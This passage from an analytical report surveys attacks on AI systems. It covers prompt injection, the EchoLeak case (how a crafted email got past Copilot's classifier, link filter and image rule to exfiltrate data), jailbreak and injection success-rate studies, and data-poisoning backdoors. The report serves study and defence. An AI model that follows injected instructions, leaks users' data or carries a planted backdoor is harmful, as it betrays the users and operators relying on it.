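# Attacks on AI Systems Through Inputs, Weights and Outputs: Access, Detectability and Impact

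## The three layers, and how access, detectability and impact are measured

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, reveal information, stop working, or serve a purpose its owner has prohibited. The study of these attacks, called adversarial machine learning, is older than chatbots. Researchers described poisoning attacks in 2006 against software that learned to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 against spam filters. Others later made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that more than 11,000 papers have been published in the field since 2021. Many later papers use terms from their taxonomy, which comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

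Programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software line by line, but an AI system learns its behaviour in training and stores it in billions of numbers. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study from the research institute RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) identify 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI. They conclude that many of these are only partly patchable, because the weakness lies in the data or the training objective and not in a single line of code that could be corrected.

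### A model as a function

A deployed language model is a function that takes an input x, applies its weights θ (the learned numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) and returns an output y. The input is everything the model reads: the user's message, the operator's standing instructions, and any documents that the surrounding software fetches. Most systems generate text partly at random, so the same x can give a different y. The model is therefore described more exactly by the probability distribution pθ(y | x), the probability of output y given input x under weights θ. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this notation to study attacks on models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

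Training sets θ. A developer starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them using a very large body of text until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. Further rounds, called fine-tuning, use smaller sets of example answers and human judgements of which answer is better. Every round changes θ using data that often comes from the open web.

Inference is the use of the finished model, whose weights stay fixed. The model computes a score for each possible next token, a decoding rule uses the scores to choose one, and that token is added to the text. This cycle repeats until the answer ends.

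Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's weights. Anyone can then run, inspect or alter a copy of these open-weight models, such as those in the Llama and DeepSeek families. Other developers keep the checkpoint on their own servers and sell access to the model, so their customers see only the input x and the output y.

An agent is a model inside a loop. The software around it carries out the commands in y, such as opening a web page or running a program, and feeds the results back as part of the next x. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of such applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. As a result, the model can treat a sentence in a web page as an instruction.

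An input attack changes the input x and leaves the weights θ alone. The best-known example is prompt injection, where the model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction to follow. A weight attack leaves its effect in θ, where it persists for every later input until somebody replaces the weights. In an output attack, the attacker either changes or replaces the output y before it reaches the reader, or collects many genuine outputs and infers from them something the owner meant to keep private. Both kinds of output attack leave x and θ unchanged. In an agent, however, an output attack can also act as an input attack, because an altered y becomes part of the next x.

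### Where other taxonomies draw the lines

Published classifications divide these attacks differently, and some attacks change category from one scheme to another. The closest official match to the three layers is *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from AISI Japan, the Japanese government's AI safety institute. It sorts twelve types of attack by four surfaces (training, model, input and output) and lists model poisoning under two of them. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which covers AI that runs on phones, separates input-level, model-level and execution-level attackers, and lists backdoors under both the input and model levels. Classifications also commonly divide attacks by life-cycle stage. *Input threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, groups together the attacks that can be made by crafting inputs to a system already in operation.

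*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by the direction in which damage travels between data and models. It puts poisoned training data and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its own restrictions) in the same class because both run from data to model. This is a reasonable way to organise the mathematics, but it is much less helpful for locating the damage, since a jailbreak, unlike poisoning, leaves the weights unchanged.

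Overlap is also a problem in the NIST scheme. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) point out in *Securing AI Systems* that model poisoning has three identifiers, and that two other entries describe the same attack with different goals. To address this, they classify attacks by technique.

Poisoning is the hardest case for any classification scheme. If an attacker plants a misleading passage on a public website and a developer collects the page and trains a model on it, the passage affects θ, so this is a weight attack. If an already trained model retrieves the page while answering a question, the weights don't change, so the same passage is an input attack. The attacker needs the same access in both cases and may not know which one happened. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, is also hard to classify because it involves both weights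 and inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call it the only attack in the literature on predictive AI that requires control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. The first is needed to plant the behaviour and the second to present the trigger. This report counts a backdoor as a weight attack because the hidden behaviour is stored in the weights.

Decoding is hard to classify because it happens between θ and y. A customer can often adjust how randomly tokens are chosen or make particular tokens more or less likely, and the NIST taxonomy classifies these settings as ordinary query access. An intruder who changed the same settings on the provider's server would alter what users receive without changing their prompts or the weights. This is an output attack, even though it happens before the output is finished.

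### The access ladder

Access means what the attacker must be able to read or change, and it ranges from web pages that anyone can edit to a developer's internal systems. NIST's 2025 taxonomy has a similar list of attacker capabilities. For predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, it lists six: training data control, model control, test data control, source code control, query access, and a "label limit", meaning the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative AI it lists four: training data control, query access, model control, and resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read at run time.

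| Rung | What the attacker can do | Nearest NIST capability |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | Publish text that a crawler or a deployed model may read | Resource control; partial control of training data |
| Ordinary queries | Send prompts, read answers, adjust permitted settings | Query access |
| Position on the network | Read or change traffic between user and model | None |
| Third-party supplier | Provide a dataset, software library or pre-trained model that the victim installs | Control of training data, source code or model |
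| Write access to a checkpoint | Alter or replace the saved weights that others will run | Model control |
| Control of training | Choose the data, the labels, the code and the objective | Control of training data, source code and model together |

NIST deliberately left the gap in the third row, treating attacks on the platforms that host AI as a matter for conventional cybersecurity. AISI Japan likewise excludes the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device. These exclusions are inconvenient when comparing harm, because a forged answer does a user no less harm when the attack behind it was conventional.

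Each rung is defined by what an attacker must reach, which indicates little about how hard it is to reach. Anyone with a free account can reach the supplier's rung by downloading an open-weight model, altering it and uploading the result under a plausible name. Model control is also easy to get over one's own copy, and Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning services as a form of it. The attack on other people begins only when they run the altered version. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that once an intruder is inside the network, conventional attacks on the AI components are often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in academic research. An employee may start near the top rung. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an insider with privileged access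 to logs, prompts, data stores and model versions, whose typical attacks include unsafe policy changes and abuse of the logs, so this kind of attacker can edit the evidence.

What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what they can change. A black-box attacker can only query a model, while a white-box attacker can inspect its weights, and intermediate cases exist, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) therefore treats the attacker's knowledge as its own axis, alongside the point of entry and the attacker's role. The distinction matters because attackers can use knowledge of one model against another. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who develops prompts on open-weight models, with full view of their internals, and then sends them to a commercial model through a normal subscription.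 This attack belongs with ordinary queries on the ladder because it needs no other access to the target.

### Detection as a choice between two explanations

A detector examines an observation, such as a prompt, an answer, a month of logs or a checkpoint, and either raises an alarm or does not. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test of whether the observation came from a clean system, whose observations follow a distribution P₀, or an attacked system, whose observations follow P₁. The true-positive rate, T, is the share of attacked cases that the detector flags. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of clean cases that it flags.

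A true-positive rate on its own is close to worthless, since a detector that always raises the alarm scores 100%. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all published work on backdoor defences reports results only for backdoored models and gives no false-positive rate for clean ones.

How well could the best conceivable detector do? The answer depends on the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁, written TV(P₀, P₁): the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. For one observation,

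T − F ≤ TV(P₀, P₁).

The proof treats a detector as a list of observations that set off the alarm. T is the probability of that list under P₁, and F is its probability under P₀. The gap between them cannot be larger than the largest gap over all possible lists, which is by definition the total variation distance. A detector that makes random choices only averages over several lists, so the same limit applies. In a hypothetical case where the distance is 0.05, no detector can catch more than 6% of attacks if the defender tolerates false alarms on at most 1% of clean cases.

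*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) gives the same inequality for a different problem and interprets it geometrically. On a graph of T against F, no detector's curve can rise more than TV above the diagonal. Pichler and colleagues express the inequality as a limit on the error rate. If attack and no attack are equally likely, any detector errs with probability at least ½ − ½TV, and a test that compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis achieves this minimum.

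Observing more samples makes detection easier. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites earlier work on detecting machine-written text, which found that if the distance for one sample is δ, detection becomes reliable with on the order of 1/δ² independent samples. Up to a constant factor, that is a hundred samples for a distance of 0.1 and ten thousand for 0.01.

A defender who sees more of the system can detect attacks at least as well as one who sees less. Applying the same function to two distributions can never move them further apart, a fact that *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) uses in its proofs. The answers a user sees are a function of the provider's full records, with most of the information removed. The provider could therefore run any test the user can, so its best test is at least as good. Pichler and colleagues rank defenders on this principle. The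 weakest has the trained model and some clean samples. The second also has the training data, the third also knows the exact distribution of clean data, and the strongest also knows the attacker's distribution. Each can do everything the weaker ones can. This ranking applies to the best possible test, so a real security team with more logs than it can read may still do worse than a small team that knows what to look for.

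An attack's detectability therefore depends on the defender. Suppose somebody replaces a model file with one that gives ordinary answers to nearly every prompt. The distance between clean and attacked is close to 0 for a customer who reads the answers, but practically 1 for an operator who has a trusted fingerprint of the original file and can detect the swap with a single comparison.

Liu and colleagues add a decomposition that fits the three layers fairly well. They treat detection as a test on pairs of prompt and response, and measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which splits into a prompt-side term and a response-side term. A pure input attack leaves the weights intact, so the model responds to the prompts as it normally would. The response-side term is therefore zero, and all the statistical evidence is in the prompts. An output filter can still be useful in practice,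 because nobody has a complete description of normal prompts and a strange answer may be easier to recognise than a strange question. In a weight attack, the prompts may be ordinary, and the shift appears in how the responses depend on them.

Defenders usually don't know what an attack looks like, although we have assumed so far that they do. Pichler and colleagues consider a defender who sees the entire training set and knows the exact distribution of clean data, but not the distribution of the attacker's samples. They prove that if the number of possible samples is unlimited, every such detector does no better than a coin toss against some combination of clean data and backdoor. If the number is finite, detection requires a training set that grows with it. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, a number with 1,889 digits, and Pichler and colleagues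 find universal detection feasible for only the smallest tabular datasets. The theorem applies to detectors meant to work against every attacker, and some detectors that make assumptions about the attacker do work. Limits on computing power can weaken the defender's position further, and cryptographic definitions of undetectability take these limits into account.

### Rare triggers and rare attacks

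Two short formulas explain a good deal of what goes wrong in practice. The numbers in both examples are invented.

The first concerns testing for a backdoor. If a trigger turns up in a random test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of n tests meets it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is one in a million. A tester who runs 100,000 prompts then has about a 9.5% chance of hitting the trigger, and needs about three million prompts to reach 95%. One in a million is also a high estimate. If the trigger is a specific five-word sequence, and the tester draws five-word prompts at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, then p is about 3 in 10²⁴, and a trillion tests have roughly a three in a trillion chance of finding it. The attacker doesn't need to search, because they already know the trigger and can type it.

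For a model that behaves exactly like the clean one except on the trigger, the formula is also an upper bound on T − F. A single random test separates the two models by a total variation distance of at most p, and n tests separate them by at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, however the tester analyses the answers. To do better, a black-box tester has to choose prompts differently, by guessing what sort of trigger an attacker would pick. A tester with white-box access can also look for traces of the trigger in the weights. Even if a prompt contains the trigger, the tester may miss the hidden behaviour if it is a subtle flaw in generated code.

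The second formula concerns alarms. Let π be the share of cases that are really attacks. Then the share of alarms that are true is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a service screens a million emails, 100 of which contain an attack, with a detector that catches 99% of attacks (T) and wrongly flags 1% of clean emails (F). It flags 99 attacks and 9,999 clean emails, so about one alarm in a hundred is true. Staff who investigate a few dozen alarms will probably find no attacks, and may understandably stop looking. For about half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.01%. If a company used the original detector to vet downloaded checkpoints, and one in a hundred of those was malicious, half the alarms would already be true. A false-positive rate that makes an email filter unworkable may be quite tolerable for a check that runs a few times a year. Detection rates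 from different layers are therefore hard to compare without also knowing how often the detector runs and how much work each alarm takes to investigate.

### Impact

Impact is the harm a successful attack does. Its components are severity, the number of users reached, and duration.

Severity depends on which property of the system fails and on what the system has permission to do. NIST groups attackers' goals into availability breakdowns, integrity violations and privacy compromises. For generative models it adds misuse, where the attacker wants forbidden output. A manipulated answer that is embarrassing in a chat window is much worse in an agent that can send money.

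Reach varies even more. A malicious instruction in one email may affect one mailbox, while a flaw in a widely used base model can pass into every application that other companies build on it. Alhajjar and colleagues rate vulnerabilities in training data as the greatest overall risk among the components they examined, because poisoned data can embed a weakness that spreads across deployments and influences behaviour over time.

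The relevant duration is the dwell time, the time between a successful attack and its discovery, so impact depends partly on detectability. If a monitor has a 2% chance of noticing an attack on any given day, the attack lasts 50 days on average; at 20%, it lasts five. The three components do not simply multiply, though, because dwell time hardly matters for some attacks. A thief who copies a customer database in a minute has done most of the damage before anybody can react, so discovering the theft after an hour is little better than discovering it after a month.

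Likelihood is separate from impact. A catastrophic attack that requires control of a developer's training run may pose less overall risk than a moderate one that anyone can try.

### The claim to be tested

There is a decent argument for the claim that attacks requiring more access are harder to detect. An attacker who works through inputs has to send the model something unusual every time, and a filter may catch it. An attacker who controls the weights can make the model misbehave only when it sees a trigger that testers are very unlikely to find by chance.

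The *Model Manipulation* part of RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) warns that changes to weights or pipelines can cause "silent misbehavior that is difficult to detect". The guide rates the consequences of such manipulation as high. It rates the difficulty as only moderate, because public model repositories have grown while checks on provenance (the verifiable record of a model's origin and changes) remain weak. If that is right, the access that makes an attack hard to detect is not always difficult to gain.

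A fair comparison of how detectable two attacks are must use the same defender and comparable false-positive rates. If a prompt injection is judged by what the provider's security team can see and a backdoor by what a customer can see, the backdoor will seem better hidden, mostly because the customer can see less.

An attacker with the lowest level of access, an ordinary subscription, can still cause substantial disruption that is hard to detect. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that make reasoning models deliberate for an extremely long time, at the provider's expense. In their simulation, with answers capped at 32,000 tokens, puzzles making up a tenth of the traffic consumed 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the service available to everyone else. A prompt filter caught 0.2% of these puzzles, and strict screening of both prompts and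 responses caught 1.6%.

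## An instruction hidden in an email: prompt injection

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and the other Office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches their mail, files and chat history before writing an answer. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could use this search to steal data just by sending the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, confidential text would leave the organisation without the employee clicking anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak. Its entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711.

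### How the email got in and the data got out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages and pastes them into the model's input next to the user's question. Many such systems convert each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and fetch the passages closest to the question. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs exploited this. A short email would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that the software would probably split into pieces, and gave each piece a heading on a different office subject. They didn't know how Copilot's retrieval worked, but in their tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

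The model cannot reliably tell that the passage is only reading material, because the email arrives through the same channel as the operator's instructions. A developer can put markers around outside text and train the model to give that text less authority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model's response to them is a learned tendency, which is weaker than a rule that the software enforces. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form. Programmers can check a form field against a fixed format, but they can't do this with emails, which have no fixed format and are often full of ordinary instructions from one person to another.

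Copilot could not send messages by itself, so the attackers' text made it include an image in its answer and put the confidential text into the image's web address. When the browser tried to load the image, it sent that address, including the confidential text, to the attackers' server.

Microsoft had defences at three points on this route, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through.
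- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A browser rule limited which sites could supply images. One of the permitted sites was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, and the researchers used it as a relay.

They also included an instruction that kept Copilot from citing the email as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

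Ravia says that the attack could leak anything in the model's context: the chat history, any document that Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This is less than the whole company's data, because Copilot could read only what the employee could read, and the context held only what it had retrieved for that conversation.

Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw privately in January. Microsoft began repairs in the spring, finished a fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. Customers did not have to install anything. The flaw was demonstrated in a product that many companies were using, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)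 records that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, or high. Both agreed that an attacker could exploit it over a network with no privileges and no action by the user.

EchoLeak's main novelty was that the victim didn't have to click a link. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That claim is a bit strong, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

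### Direct attacks, indirect attacks and altered images

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into material that the model will read while working for someone else. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the conversation. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and lists web pages, files, stored memories and the descriptions of an agent's tools among the places where indirect attacks can be hidden.

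The difference matters for detection because the two kinds of attack run under different accounts. A provider that catches a direct attack can suspend the attacker's account and read its history. An indirect attack runs under the victim's account, during a task the victim really did request, and the attacker may have no account at all. Reddy and Gujral's hypothetical attacker could not query Copilot and needed only an email address to write to, which puts the attack on the lowest rung of the access ladder.

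Images allow another kind of input attack. Some attackers simply put readable words in a picture, so that a text filter misses them. Others change the pixels slightly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, a toolkit for testing models against attacks, define the second kind as an optimisation problem. If v is the original image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, the attacker looks for an altered image v′ that makes a chosen harmful output as probable as possible, subject to

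‖v′ − v‖∞ ≤ ε.

Under this condition, no pixel value may change by more than ε. If ε were 8/255, for example, each colour channel of a pixel in an ordinary digital photograph could change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, which most people would not notice.

To find the right changes, the attacker computes how the output's probability responds to each pixel. This requires the weights, so the attacker needs white-box access to the target or to a similar model on which to prepare the image. Logging also helps less than it does with a malicious email, where an investigator can read the instruction. A perturbed image looks like an ordinary photograph, and the investigator needs the clean original or a specialised test to find anything wrong.

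### What a defender can observe

A text injection leaves evidence in several places. In EchoLeak, the email stayed in a mailbox, a passage from it entered the prompt, the answer contained a strange address, and a request went out to a server. An operator who records these steps can filter them as they happen and search the records later, including for attacks made before researchers published the method. Aim Labs' email would have been fairly conspicuous to anyone who read it, because it repeated the same instructions under several unrelated headings.

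The attacker can't remove this evidence entirely, since an input attack works only if something in the input differs from normal. But the difference may not be in the wording. A request to gather the project files is alarming if it comes from a stranger instead of a manager, yet a classifier given only the words will treat both requests the same. Ravia concedes that Aim Labs' email could easily pass for instructions to a person, which made detecting it "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)". He adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training classifiers. He suggests treating it as a warning sign when an outside message contains instructions that refer to data beyond the message itself. This seems a better test than looking for suspicious phrases, though it would also flag a client's email saying "please send me your latest price list".

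False alarms add to the problem. In the earlier example of a detector screening a million emails, the operator could save staff time by letting the detector block messages automatically, but Copilot would then lose access to roughly 10,000 legitimate emails.

Different defenders also see different parts of an attack. Researchers showed this in June 2025 with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a crafted email with visually hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's web address. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI was in a position to see it, but the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software could not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

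Ordinary users are the least able to spot an injection. When Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that people without programming experience could use, VentureBeat quoted Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, as saying it was not "fair" to tell such users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an injection. The security firm PromptArmor had got Cowork to send private data out through Anthropic's own web address, which the agent's restrictions allowed. EchoLeak had used a trusted Microsoft address in much the same way. A rule that checks only the destination of network traffic would have recorded both as visits to approved sites.

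### Do stealthier attacks succeed more often?

The more innocent an injection looks, the more often it should get past a working filter. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 250 handwritten injections, 25 in each of ten categories, including blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, emotional appeals, flattery, and obfuscation, which encodes the instruction so that a filter cannot read it. The target was a simulated email assistant behind one of three filters. The weakest checked for forbidden words and phrases, the next also checked for odd structure, and the strongest added checks for manipulation and for requests unrelated to email.

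Wang gave each prompt a stealth score with two equally weighted parts. Prompts scored higher if they were longer, up to a cap, and if they had a lower density of obvious injection keywords. The correlation between stealth and success was about 0.21 under the keyword filter and 0.71 under the strongest filter. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with stealth would account for about 4% of the variation in success under the keyword filter and 50% under the strongest.

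The study's definitions limit what its results show. "Success" meant that a prompt passed the filter, and no language model ever read it. "Stealth" meant that a prompt was long and free of telltale words, but a person might find such a prompt highly suspicious. The correlations also appear to rest on only ten points, one per category, since Wang plots success rates and a single prompt can only pass or fail. With ten points, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.74 for the first correlation and from about 0.15 to 0.93 for the second. The intervals overlap so much that the study gives only weak evidence that the relation is stronger under the better filter.

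Its results for the filters are more useful. Averaged over the ten categories, 56% of attacks passed the keyword filter, 43% passed the middle one and 36% passed the strongest, so the best true-positive rate was 64%. The pass rate for role-play prompts fell from 68% with the keyword filter to 12% with the strongest, because these prompts tend to use the same few phrases. The rate for obfuscated prompts fell only from 84% to 76%. Wang explains that a capable model can decode the text, while the filter sees only the encoded version. Obfuscated prompts passed the strongest filter slightly more often than the middle one (76% against 72%), which should be impossible if the strongest is the middle filter with extra checks, as Wang describes it. The difference is one prompt in 25, but it suggests that the strongest filter did not include everything in the middle one. Wang also reports no false-positive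 rate, so the 64% detection rate is hard to judge.

*AttackEval* also gives a success rate of 97.6% for obfuscation combined with emotional manipulation, but Wang calculated this figure rather than measuring it. The formula takes the chance that at least one of the two attacks would pass on its own, then adds a bonus for working well together. This seems backwards for a filter, which can block a prompt for either of its two suspicious features, so combining attacks could just as easily lower the rate.

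Wang and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *OpenRT*. They measured how natural an attack's text was by its perplexity under another language model, Qwen3-32B. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Natural prose scores low and scrambled text scores high, and for this reason some defenders use perplexity as a filter.

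The paper reports that the effectiveness of attacks against GPT-5.2 "does not correlate with stealthiness". An attack called SeqAR had the most natural text, with a perplexity of 4.18, and succeeded 25% of the time. Mousetrap had a perplexity of 17.01 and succeeded 97.5% of the time. FlipAttack, which rearranges characters, had a perplexity of 412.15 and succeeded 13.5% of the time. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, but across the eleven attacks whose perplexity it states in its discussion, the rank correlation between perplexity and success is about 0.28. Less natural prompts therefore did slightly better, the opposite of what we would expect if stealth helped, but with so few points the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

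The two studies don't really conflict, because they measure different stages. An injection has to pass the filter and then influence the model, so

P(success) = P(passes the filter) × P(the model complies, given that it passed).

*AttackEval* measured only the first factor. *OpenRT* sent jailbreaks to real models and had another model judge whether the answers were fully harmful, which mostly measures the second factor. Natural wording helps an attacker get past a filter that looks for unnatural wording, but there is no obvious reason it would make a model more willing to give harmful answers. Neither study tested indirect injections against a live, filtered assistant such as Copilot, so the relation that matters most for EchoLeak is still unmeasured.

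*OpenRT* also shows that natural text can still be easy to recognise. SeqAR's successful prompts were almost copies of one another, with an average difference of 0.087 on a scale where identical prompts score 0, and *Rainbow Teaming*'s differed by less than 0.001. A defender who had seen one such prompt could catch most of the others by comparison. The defender would need a saved copy of the first prompt, which is a good reason to log prompts even when the filter misses an attack.

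### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The results have improved quickly, but the companies are hard to rank because their tests differ. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, from TechRepublic, covers OpenAI's results from August 2026. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures, and The Decoder covers Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July.

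| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Indirect attacks, average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | Direct attacks | 0.01% | Cross |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% | Cross |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
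| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect attacks, security firm Gray Swan's benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

OpenAI reported the GPT-6 Sol results as robustness scores of 99.99% and 97.13%, which the table converts into success rates. In September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and described it in the system card as its most robust model yet on the external indirect-injection benchmark.

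In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones. This is probably because direct attacks always arrive in the user's messages, which a developer can train the model to rank below the operator's rules. An indirect attack arrives in a document that the model needs for its task, and the task may legitimately involve following instructions in that document. A coding agent, for example, has to follow some of the instructions in a project's setup file to be useful.

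Safeguards outside the model greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and on 0.5% with them. In both cases, the model wrote out its reasoning first. With reasoning turned off and the safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments. This is probably the best evidence that detection and filtering work against the kinds of attack the developer anticipated.

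A result of zero in such a test doesn't rule out a low failure rate. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true rate of 2.3% would still give a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Attackers also don't choose at random, and will use attacks the test left out. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks, attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but one working attack is enough to show that the problem remains.

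OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The 2026 figures do not contradict this. Attack success rates have fallen because developers trained models against more attacks and added better filters, but instructions and data still enter the model as one sequence. These methods can make successful attacks rare, but they cannot guarantee that an unfamiliar attack will fail.

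### How much harm one email can do

An injection usually affects only one user or one session immediately, whereas poisoned training text can affect everyone who uses the resulting model. EchoLeak worked only against the employee whose mailbox held the email, and only when a question brought that email into the model's context. Deleting the email would have ended the attack.

The severity of an attack depends on what the system is allowed to do. In a weblog post, Willison calls the dangerous combination "the lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Data theft requires all three, so a defender who removes one can stop it without having to recognise malicious emails. Amazon did this by no longer displaying links in its Q assistant after researchers found a similar leak there. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside email from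 internal documents and giving the assistant no more access than a task requires. These restrictions make the assistant less useful, since people buy Copilot largely because it can read everything. An agent with wider permissions can also do worse things than leak data. The attackers' goals in PromptArmor's benchmark include ransomware and unauthorised changes to company systems.

Attackers can make up for some of the limited reach by repeating the attack, which takes little effort. They can send the same email to every address at a company, or reword it until a version works. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, a more than fourfold increase. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about eight attempts would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some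 situations evidently resist an attack however often it is repeated, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent overstates the danger.

Repeated attempts also produce more evidence. An attacker who sends 200 emails through a filter that catches 64% of them will set off about 128 alarms, and a burst of similar alarms from one source is much easier to notice than a single alarm among thousands of false ones. An attacker is hardest to catch when they send one well-worded message to one carefully chosen person, although that single attempt will probably fail.

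## A few hundred poisoned documents: backdoors learned in training

An attacker can leave a lasting effect in the weights of someone else's model just by publishing text that the model trains on. Deleting the web page afterwards does not undo the effect, whereas deleting an email removes any prompt injection inside it. Until recently, it was unclear how much text such an attack requires.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to create a simple backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (roughly the number of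 weights).

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They trained each size of model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found uses computing efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, and ran every combination three times.

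In the test for the backdoor, each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger. The measure was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. A rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000, for the largest.

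### A fixed number of documents

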